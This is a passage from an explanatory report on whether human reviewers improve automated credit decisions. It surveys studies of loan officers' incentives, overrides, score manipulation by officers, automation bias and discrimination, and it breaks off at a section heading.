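Blame also falls unevenly on officers, partly because of selective labels. Suppose an officer approves 25 applicants whom the model refused and whose true risk is 4%. On average 24 repay and one defaults, so the lender gains £4,500. A manager who looks only at defaults sees a £2,700 loss attributed to the officer. A colleague who confirmed all 25 refusals would have cost the lender £4,500, but no record would show it. An officer who fears blame will therefore confirm refusals, and if she overrides the model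 at all, it will be to refuse someone it approved.

European banking rules contain a similar asymmetry, for a different reason. Some banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and a lower estimate of risk can save them money. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) requires these banks to document overrides of a borrower's risk grade, record who was responsible, and analyse how loans have performed after each person's overrides. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, writes common standards for bank supervision. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank sets a maximum override rate for each model and limits overrides that lower a risk estimate, but not those that raise one.

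These rules govern risk grades, and a bank can still approve or decline a loan for other reasons. They sensibly guard against officers who make risky borrowers look safe. But when the grade decides the loan, they subject officers who help a misjudged applicant to more scrutiny than officers who let the refusal stand.

### Bonuses

A bonus based on the number of loans pushes officers towards approval. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a company experiment in which a lender moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers originated loans at a 31% higher rate, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Cole, Kanz and Klapper assigned different pay schemes to loan officers who made 14,675 decisions on real applications. Some schemes rewarded every approval, while others also penalised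 defaults. Officers with strong incentives to approve gave similar applicants better risk ratings, so the bonus affected their stated judgement as well as their final decision.

A performance measure can also cover too short a period. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender that judged its loan examiners on a short-term outcome instead of long-term profit. Measured by long-term profit, the examiners' decisions were biased against immigrant and older applicants. A reviewer who pursued the lender's long-run profit would have approved more of these applicants, which would have benefited both them and the lender.

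### Officers who changed the inputs

Loan officers can affect an automated credit decision even when they cannot override it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) found this at a large European bank, using data on 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010, handled by 5,634 loan officers. The system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's details and run the score again.

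A loan officer's bonus could reach 25% of her salary and depended on the volume and terms of her loans, not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank ranked its officers at least weekly. After an officer made a loan, another department took responsibility for it.

Officers ran the score 1.83 times per application on average. In one case, an applicant for a €4,000 loan had debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. These figures gave a rating of 12, and the cut-off was 11. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and got an 11. She then entered debts of €19,000, and the application failed again. She changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

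The bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The change gave the researchers a natural test. Under the old cut-off, applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 runs, while those that first scored 15, and so failed, averaged 3.23. Under the new cut-off, the jump moved to between 11 and 12, where the average rose from 1.93 runs to 2.76.

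At the cut-off, loans with more runs defaulted more often, which would not be expected if officers were only correcting typing errors. Among loans that ended exactly at the old cut-off, 7.09% of those with one or two runs defaulted within a year, compared with 12.15% of those with more than two. At the new cut-off, the rates were 7.83% and 10.11%. The difference almost disappeared at ratings well inside the cut-off, where an officer had little to gain from manipulation. Defaults were also higher when officers reran the score quickly and when they reduced the recorded debts or expenses, which they could do by leaving items out, whereas adding income would have required a document.

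Some of the reruns were surely honest, and the data cannot show which ones, but the overall pattern is hard to explain without manipulation. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

The officers were selling loans, so the study does not show how an independent reviewer without a bonus would behave. It does suggest that a reviewer who can correct the file can, in practice, change the decision when an applicant is near the cut-off. The bank's main systems kept only the last run. Only one little-used risk system stored the earlier runs, and most officers did not know that it did. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, found similar gaming at an American car lender, where underwriters favoured risky loans just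 below a limit on loan size relative to the car's value.

### How a firm divides authority between a person and an AI

When employees' goals differ from the firm's, the firm could give the final say to an AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this choice mathematically. In the paper's model, a firm has several options, one of which is best for the firm and another best for the employee. The firm doesn't know at first which is which, and picking blindly is worse than doing nothing.

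The AI identifies the options with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee identifies them with probability *e*, which rises with her effort, but she dislikes effort. The firm first decides who makes the final decision, and the employee then decides how hard to work. The firm earns *B* from its own favourite option and α*B* from the employee's, where α is at most 1. The employee gets *b* from her favourite and β*b* from the firm's.

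If the employee has the final say, she chooses her own favourite option when she has found it and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation, so the firm's expected payoff is eαB + (1 − e)EB. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, and the firm's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Her gain from a little more success is (1 − Eβ)b with authority and (1 − E)b without it. She therefore works at least as hard when she has authority, and in both cases she works less as the AI improves. The table applies these equations to an invented case with B = 100, α = 0.8, b = 1 and β = 0.5, where effort costs her e²/2.

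| AI's success rate | Employee's success rate if she decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 74.0 | 40% | 72.8 |
| 70% | 65% | 76.5 | 30% | 77.2 |
| 90% | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 90.8 |

Without AI, this employee would always succeed and the firm would get 80. A free AI that works 60% or 70% of the time makes the firm worse off, because it doesn't make up for her reduced effort. This result depends on how strongly her effort responds to the AI, and the invented example assumes a very strong response. But it illustrates why, according to Athey and colleagues, a firm may choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even choose an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid them.

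The last row is closest to a lender with a good credit model. The firm prefers to let the AI decide, in which case the employee contributes almost nothing. If the law gives her the final say, her success rate rises from 10% to 55%, which supports the ICO's emphasis on real authority. But giving her the final say also costs the firm 6.3, so the firm has a motive to grant her authority formally and discourage her from using it.

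But the employee in the model works harder to find the option that suits her, which might be a loan that earns her a bonus rather than an applicant whom the score misjudged. The equations leave out the applicant's welfare. The paper is purely theoretical, with no data on how people respond, and it does not consider pay schemes that could bring the employee's interests closer to the firm's.

### When a fine or a right to complain changes the sums

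For the earlier applicants at a predicted 18.4%, a careful review loses the lender £7 and a rushed one makes £1. A lender with 10,000 such refusals a year therefore saves £80,000 by rushing the reviews. A £400,000 fine for rushing, similar in size to the German fines for poor explanations, would outweigh that saving only if the lender's chance of being fined were above 20% a year. Bad publicity or an order to redo past decisions would lower that threshold. Even so, if a regulator can detect missing reviews but not rushed ones, the main result will be more rushed reviews.

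A right to complain can work better than reviewing every refusal, because it changes which cases the reviewer sees. Take 1,000 refused applicants rated as 18.4% risks, of whom 100 are really 4% risks. Carefully reviewing them all would cost £25,000 and earn £18,000. Suppose instead that the lender reviews only complaints, and that half of the 4% risks complain but only 5% of the others do. The reviewer gets 95 cases, 50 of which are 4% risks. Review then costs £2,375 and earns £9,000, so the lender profits from a right it might have opposed.

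This works only if wrongly refused applicants complain more often than the rest. If 5% of both groups complain, the reviewer gets 50 cases, only five of which are 4% risks, and the lender loses £350. Giving applicants specific reasons for a refusal helps them judge whether to complain. Even in the favourable case, the other 50 wrongly refused applicants never complain, so they get nothing.

Lawmakers could instead make the lender pay £200 to each wrongly refused applicant, which would raise the value of review to the lender from £18 to the full £38. But someone must first identify those applicants. A lender that never reviews its refusals produces no evidence that any were wrong, so if it pays only for mistakes that are discovered, it has a new reason not to look for them.

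## Do loan officers improve on a credit model's decisions?

Loan officers who decide without a credit model have mostly earned their employers less than a model would have. Officers who can change a model's recommendation sometimes improve on it, mainly when they have information about the borrower that the model lacks. The evidence comes from car loans, microloans, small-business loans and credit between companies. Most of it measures the lender's profit or whether borrowers paid on time, not whether each applicant got the right decision.

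### Officers working without a model

Jansen and colleagues studied 140,000 applications for American car loans that were randomly assigned to human underwriters or to software. Random assignment gives the humans and the software a similar mix of applicants, so a difference in results should come from the underwriting. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit each, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms. If 100 in every 1,000 of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 93 in every 1,000 of the software's would have.

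Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly steady. This is a problem for the usual plan of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to a person. A case can be hard because there are many figures to combine, which software does well, or because the figures leave out something important, which software cannot fix.

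The experiment compared human underwriting with full automation. Nobody reviewed the software's recommendations, so the 10.2% is not the cost of adding a reviewer to a model. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei finds that car lenders differ widely in how far they have automated, and examines the COVID-19 pandemic for a possible reason, since a sudden shock can make past data a poor guide.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, examined why loan officers do worse than a model. Liu studied a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans, averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000), to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. The lender had no scoring model and assigned applicants to loan officers at random. Every borrower paid roughly the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend.

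Liu trained a model on some of the lender's roughly 30,000 loans and used it to predict repayment on the rest. Giving the larger loans to borrowers with better predicted repayment would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. This figure comes from a simulation, and some borrowers might have struggled to repay a larger loan.

The officers considered between 25 and 56 items in an applicant's file, while 147 items helped the model predict repayment. Officers also seemed to weigh each item separately, more or less adding up the good and bad points, whereas a model can take account of how items combine. For example, heavy debt might matter little for a shop with rising sales but a great deal for one with falling sales.

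Officers also overreacted to striking figures. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had a very bad figure somewhere in their accounts, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. Such a figure therefore does indicate a higher risk of default, but the officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than that risk justified.

### Soft information

Economists call the facts and figures in a borrower's file hard information. Soft information is what a lender learns that is difficult to record as data, such as whether a borrower's explanation for a bad month is convincing. The loan officers in Liu's study collected it mainly by telephone.

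To measure soft information, Liu built a separate model of each officer to predict from the file alone how much that officer would lend. If the model predicted a loan of 55,000 yuan and the officer approved 70,000, Liu attributed the extra 15,000 to soft information. These differences strongly predicted how the loans turned out, which they would not have done if they were just random mistakes or good moods. So the same officers who used the file badly also learned useful things that were not in it. Striking figures even helped them do this, because an officer who saw an odd jump in cash flow was more likely to find out what had caused it.

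A World Economic Forum article (2014) also concluded that loan officers were valuable, despite their biases, at a lender whose automated model used more than 700 data points on each borrower.

Sometimes a reliable fact is missing because the application form has no place for it. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. One described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the bank's system recorded him as having no income. Another recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which an employee had to process by hand.

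Most of the lending systems in these interviews used fixed rules and no machine learning. Staff were normally expected to approve a loan with a green light and refuse one with a red light. A yellow light sent the case to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system. Staff could also depart from the recommendation in special cases. But an applicant like the man with the severance payment might get a red light, and he would then depend on an adviser who notices the problem and makes the effort to start a manual process.

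Personal knowledge can also hurt an applicant. One adviser told Züger and colleagues about coworkers who turned down a sound business because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. The interviews can't show how often officers help or harm, since they include no data on loan outcomes, and people who work in lending may overrate their own judgement.

### Letting lenders adjust a score

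Suppliers often deliver goods to a business and let it pay later, which makes them lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 of them. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose model scores businesses from 0 to 100 and recommends how much credit to give each one. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study individually.

At the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended credit limit, with instructions to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw no change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

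The slider also removed some paperwork. Staff at many suppliers had to attach a Credit2B report to each credit decision, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so the report now matched the decision. After the change, these suppliers' departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more than the other group's. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

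Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Fewer of their debts also went to collection agencies. These suppliers had moved towards customers the model rated as riskier, so they seem to have known which of those customers the model had underrated.

Nearly all of the benefit came from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private companies with accounts. Perhaps a person's knowledge matters only when there is too little public information about a business for a model to assess it well. But Costello and colleagues did not register these groups in advance, which increases the risk that a pattern in one of them is due to chance.

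The slider made payment worse among customers who bought from many competing suppliers, but orders grew 68% more for suppliers who had it. A supplier may well accept slower payment in return for a bigger order. If so, suppliers were setting credit limits partly to increase sales, much as loan officers make loans when their bonuses depend on volume.

The suppliers without the slider were not bound by the model. Some firms already let their staff depart from its limits before the experiment, so the study compares more discretion with less. Across both groups and the whole study period, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. Credit2B did not save the slider's settings, so the researchers inferred its use from how much each supplier lent. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

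### A lender that brought its officers back

Loan officers made the lending decisions at a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang from 2016 to 2020. Software then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company brought officers back to make the final decision after seeing the software's recommendation. It did so partly because a new 24% cap on its interest rates limited how much it could charge risky borrowers to cover their defaults. It also faced more competition and wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses.

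In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024, comparing each officer's decision with the software's recommendation for the same loan. All the loans come from the latest of the three arrangements, so the study cannot show which arrangement worked best.

The software used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and its amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigned the application to an officer for a thorough review. The officer spent about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and had to write down the reasons for the decision.

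| Average per approved loan | Software's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

Officers were more generous than the software on all three terms, and the lender still made about 9% more profit. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

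The software's profit is an estimate, because nobody borrowed on its terms, and the 9% depends heavily on how the researchers made that estimate. In an example from the paper, the software recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the lender earned ¥5,933. The researchers assumed that he would have drawn half as much with half the limit, so they estimated the software's profit at ¥3,491. But the software's limit would have covered everything he drew. If he had borrowed the full ¥100,000 at the software's higher rate, the profit would have been about ¥6,982, twice that estimate, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender more than ¥1,000.

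Chen and colleagues defend their assumption with evidence that borrowers draw more when their limits are higher. When they assumed instead that borrowers draw the same amount wherever the limit allows, their findings about when officers help became much weaker. They also count any return above the interest rate at which banks lend to each other as profit, which favours whoever lends more. The officers set limits 27% higher than the software's and made 9% more profit, so their return on each yuan approved was lower.

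On average, officers added only about ¥0.2 to profit for every ¥100 lent. The study is more informative about when officers do well or badly. The table shows how much an officer's contribution to profit differs between loans with each feature and loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Difference per ¥100 lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +¥0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | +¥0.4 |
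| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +¥0.2 |
| Officer approved it at the busiest times of day | −¥0.2 |
| Officer was behind on the number of loans approved | −¥0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −¥1.0 |
| Borrower also owed money to other lenders | −¥1.5 |

The gains fit the idea that officers contribute soft information. But an officer who wants to approve a larger loan may also write more in its favour, and larger loans tended to be more profitable in this study, so the notes may not explain all of the gains. Favouritism could explain the loss on borrowers from an officer's own province. Debts to other lenders are hard information, which the software had already analysed. The researchers suspect that officers trusted their own judgement too much in these cases.

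In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on their loans' default rate as well as the number they approved. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains. A shared home province did less harm, but tiredness, overconfidence and falling behind colleagues did more. The new targets may not explain all of this, because the company separated its loan and sales departments at about the same time.

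Chen and colleagues' sample also includes borrowers whom the model would have refused. Such evidence is rare because a lender that follows its model doesn't make these loans, so it can't learn whether they would have been repaid. The software had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans in the sample, or about 11,000. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, so most of those 11,000 must have repaid it.

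That does not prove the software was wrong to refuse them. The officers chose which refusals to overturn, and the applicants they also refused may have been much worse risks. Nobody can check, because the company doesn't keep records of refused applications, which it says Chinese privacy rules prevent. Its debt collectors are also persistent, and if they can't reach a borrower, they may contact his relatives and business associates to pressure him. China has no personal bankruptcy.

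### Knowing when to disagree

A reviewer who improves some decisions and worsens others needs to know when to disagree with the algorithm. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with people who evaluate loan applications, found that conflicts within the algorithm's own reasoning were a useful sign. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan but list a long record of prompt repayment among its main reasons. Such contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree in cases where disagreeing helped. Disagreements that arose only because people and the algorithm weigh information differently did not help.

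Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who co-wrote the paper, described the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Evaluators were usually right to follow the algorithm because it was already very accurate, and disagreeing with it too often made their decisions worse. The gains came from a fairly small number of corrections.

The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be correct. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone, wrongly refusing fewer applicants without a significant rise in loans that went bad. Lu gave no figures in the interview, so the gain can't be compared with the 10.2% from the car loans.

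A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of good review. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 1,000 applicants. A reviewer who overrides it 30 times and corrects 15 of its mistakes also makes 15 new ones, which still leaves 20 wrong decisions. A reviewer who overrides it only 12 times but is right 10 times reduces the total to 12.

Explanations may not be enough if the evaluator has little other information. In another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made much better decisions when they had both the machine's explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant. The combination made them reconsider their first impressions and reduced gender bias.

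Gender bias is a risk when people make these decisions. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied human evaluators on an online micro-lending platform and found bias in both their preferences and their beliefs about men and women as borrowers. Both biases favoured women, so human review did not give men equal consideration.

### Can software learn the adjustments?

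If people change a model's scores in predictable ways, a bank could build those changes into the model and do without the people. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, tested how predictable the changes were at a large American bank, using 37,449 risk ratings of 4,414 business customers from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1 (safest) to 15, and a manager then set the final rating. These managers did not sell loans, and the bank judged them on how much risk they took on.

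The loan officers often changed the scorecard's rating, usually to a riskier one and occasionally by a lot, such as from 7 to 13. Even so, machine learning could reproduce their final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Most of the predictive power came from the customers' finances, which the scorecard already covered, and less came from judgements such as how good a company's management was.

The 95% covers all final ratings, including those the manager left unchanged, so it overstates how well software can predict the changes themselves. Software would also still need someone to judge the quality of a company's management. The cases it gets wrong could include those in which the manager knew something unusual. Patterns in past ratings would not have revealed, for example, the severance payment of the man in Germany.

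Copying the managers would also copy their mistakes. Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately ignored whether customers defaulted, partly because only 359 did, so their results don't show whether the managers' caution was justified. They found that some managers were consistently stricter than others, so a customer's rating depended partly on who reviewed it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people could do | Compared with | Result |
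|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Decide alone | Software deciding alone | Software earned 10.2% more |
| Liu | Set the loan size without a model | A simulated rule | The rule earned at least 38% more |
| Costello and colleagues | Raise or lower a recommended limit | Suppliers with less discretion | Late payment fell 13% more |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Accept or reject a recommendation | People alone and the algorithm alone | People and the algorithm together did best |
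| Chen and colleagues | Overturn a refusal or change the terms | Estimated profit on the software's terms | Officers earned about 9% more |

In the first two studies, people had to do everything, including combining the figures in the file. In the other three, software had already combined the figures, and people only had to spot what it had missed. That probably explains much of the difference in results. So when software outperforms unaided officers, that is weak evidence against human review, but strong evidence against asking a reviewer to ignore the score and start again from the same file.

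The information a reviewer can gather matters as much. A supplier may visit its customers' premises and take their orders every week. The Zhejiang officers had half an hour with each applicant. A reviewer at an online consumer lender who sees only the data the model used, and never speaks to the applicant, can do little beyond catching obvious contradictions. For the woman with the £8,000 loan, a phone call about her missed payment would probably help more than a review of her score.

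Incentives explain some of the software's advantage in car loans. The gap between people and software was wider near underwriting limits, where human underwriters had the most to gain from bending the rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the underwriters also had a reason to charge too little, because a lower rate helped them win customers from other lenders. Software has no sales target, and human reviewers without one might also have done better than these underwriters, but the experiment didn't include such reviewers.

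How far officers can behave this way depends on the type of loan. Liu's lender fixed the interest rate, so its officers could not lower it to win business. Trade credit usually carries no interest, and the supplier makes its money on the goods. A result about how suppliers set credit limits may therefore apply poorly to personal loans, where the lender's whole return comes from interest and fees.

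Finally, a reviewer can correct only the mistakes she has the power to reverse. The Zhejiang officers mostly overturned refusals. When the software recommended approval, they might change the terms but rarely turned the applicant down. The American bank's managers mostly changed ratings against the applicant, so someone whom the model had wrongly marked as risky had much better prospects in Zhejiang. The legal rights to review in Britain and the EU matter most to refused applicants, so a study of officers who mainly catch bad approvals is of little help in judging those rights.

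### What profit and default leave out

A lender's profit can rise at the borrower's expense. The software in the car-loan experiment charged higher interest rates than the human underwriters, which presumably accounts for part of its extra profit. In Zhejiang, a borrower who owed ¥100,000 for a year would have paid about ¥3,600 less at the officers' average rate than at the software's, and the study counts that saving as a loss.

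Default rates are incomplete in a different way, because they cover only people who got loans. A lender could lower its default rate, and so appear to improve, by refusing everyone with an unusual income, including the man with the severance payment. Of the results in this section, the fall in wrongful refusals in *The Power of Disagreement* comes closest to measuring how review affects applicants. But that measure counts a refusal as wrong only if the applicant would have repaid, regardless of whether the lender used accurate data or treated similar people alike.

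A study of average profit can also miss corrections that matter a great deal to a few applicants. Suppose a reviewer finds three files in 1,000 in which the credit agency has mixed up two people. At a margin of £300 per loan, correcting them earns the lender at most £900, too little for such a study to detect. To measure these corrections, someone independent would have to reopen a sample of refused applications, check the records and speak to the applicants, which takes far longer than counting defaults.

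## When do reviewers catch a model's errors?

Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer can fail by letting any of those 50 refusals stand, or by approving any of the other 950 applicants. Automation bias, or trusting the model too much, makes reviewers miss its errors. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when following it would give better results, makes them overturn sound decisions.

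### Why people trust a model too much or too little

Effort is one cause of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. A loan officer who must justify every override in writing also faces extra work when correcting a model. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so a rate measured in one job doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

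Experts often trust a model too little. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, cite research in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers discounted a model's advice, which can make their results worse than the model's alone. People tolerate fewer mistakes from an algorithm than from a person, distrust it on subjective questions, and may see it as a threat to their authority. But the paper also cites research in which recruiters screened CVs badly because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

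The same reviewer can trust a model too much on some questions and too little on others. For example, a loan officer might follow the model on an applicant with an unusual income, where the model is weak, and overrule it on how to weigh debts against sales, where it is strong.

### What the override rate leaves out

Three hypothetical reviewers each check the same 1,000 refusals. Anna and Ben both reverse 2% of the correct refusals, but Ben finds twice as many of the wrong ones as Anna. Carla reverses 59 refusals at random without reading the files.

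| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals reversed | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Ben | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 5.9% | 29 |
| Carla | 3 of 50 | 56 of 950 | 5.9% | 103 |

Anna's reviews reduce the lender's wrong decisions from 50 to 49, and Ben's reduce them to 29. Carla overrides the model as often as Ben does but doubles the number of errors. A regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell Ben from Carla, and would probably think Anna slightly too deferential.

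The last column simplifies by counting both kinds of error equally. In the earlier loan figures, a wrong approval costs the lender more than a wrong refusal does. But a wrong refusal costs the lender and the applicant together more than a wrong approval costs the lender. A lender that considers only its own losses will therefore want a more cautious reviewer than the applicants would.

Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound refusals that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

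he > f(1 − e), or e > f/(f + h)

Anna's threshold is 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%, so she barely helps at an error rate of 5%. Ben's is 2.4%. Suppose the lender improves its model until only five refusals in 1,000 are wrong. Ben corrects four of them but reverses about 20 sound refusals, so 21 decisions end up wrong, compared with five under the model alone. To be useful again, he would have to reverse far fewer sound refusals. He would also have much less practice at spotting errors, because at ten minutes a file he would meet a wrong refusal only about once every four working days.

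A lender could not draw up this table for its real staff. It can see whether the people Ben approved repay, but repayment doesn't prove he was right to approve them, since most people with a 20% risk of default repay too. It can't identify the ten wrong refusals he left in place, because people who are refused have no loan to repay (the selective labels problem). To measure *h* and *f*, someone has to give reviewers cases with known answers, as researchers do in experiments.

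### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would follow a fair model and correct a discriminatory one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The experiment involved 1,411 people in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half working in banking and half in human resources.

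The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken part in two exercises a few months earlier. In one, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300. The applicant could repay any amount, including nothing. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on the repayment. The human resources staff hired people for the other exercise, which was adding up numbers. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, after seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

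Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told both of these groups which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

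The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The bankers earned less by ignoring the model's advice. In all three groups, the applicants they chose repaid between 107 and 110 points on average, about what randomly chosen applicants would have repaid. The fair model's recommended applicants repaid 115, and the generic model's repaid 120. These figures may overstate the models' performance, because the researchers did not keep back any applicants for a separate test. But since the bankers chose no better than chance, they had little basis for telling good advice from bad.

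Even this weak influence passed on some of the generic model's bias. Professionals chose Italians less often with the generic model than without it. Professionals without a model favoured women, but the published accounts differ on how the models affected this preference. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, the fair model removed the preference and the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. The longer report's detailed analysis shows a clear reversal only among male professionals, and describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men. The fair model did not stop German professionals from preferring Germans.

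These results combine hiring and lending decisions, so they are weaker evidence about lenders than they appear. Bankers who decided alone showed no measurable bias by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the model had not followed it more than the others. Despite the warning, users of the generic model rated it just as fair as users of the fair model rated theirs. A lender therefore cannot rely on its reviewers' own accounts of how they use a model.

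Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally saw themselves as representing their employer. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

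Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent two professions, and the experiment did not include an employer or sales target. Still, the interviews suggest that a reviewer may recognise an unfair refusal and uphold it anyway. To an observer, this would look the same as automation bias, but giving reviewers better explanations or more time would not fix it.

### A banker with the final say

Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in other people's personal loans. The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. The model correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time. They then picked 24 loans whose outcomes they knew, and asked 27 experienced bankers to advise on them in September 2021.

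Each banker judged ten of the loans twice, before and after seeing the model's risk rating, and made the final decision on whether to recommend the investment. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one. The bankers took about ten minutes on average, or half a minute per judgement.

Seeing the model's rating brought the bankers' recommendations closer to it, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the model's. The bankers were three percentage points less accurate than the model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse.

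It did not measurably improve the advice either. The bankers made 270 final recommendations, of which about 81 differed from the model's, a much higher override rate than Ben's. A recommendation to invest or not to invest is either right or wrong, so every override either corrected an error or created one. A three-point loss of accuracy therefore implies roughly 37 corrections and 44 new mistakes. With so few bankers and loans, the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of a few points.

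In the second stage, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, first without advice and then with it. Customers who learned that a banker had worked with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than customers who got it from the AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier loans.

A third group received the banker's advice without learning that she had used an AI, and followed it about as closely as customers who knew. Customers were therefore probably not reasoning that a banker and a model together would be more accurate than either alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people followed the advice out of emotional trust in the human adviser.

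This trust made customers better off because it led them to follow the advice more closely. But they would presumably have trusted a banker who merely signed off on the model's output just as much, which gives banks a commercial reason to advertise human involvement whether or not it is meaningful. The experiment measured the quality of the advice and customers' use of it, but did not test whether a banker would approve a borrower whom the model had wrongly refused.

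### Time, explanations and a first opinion

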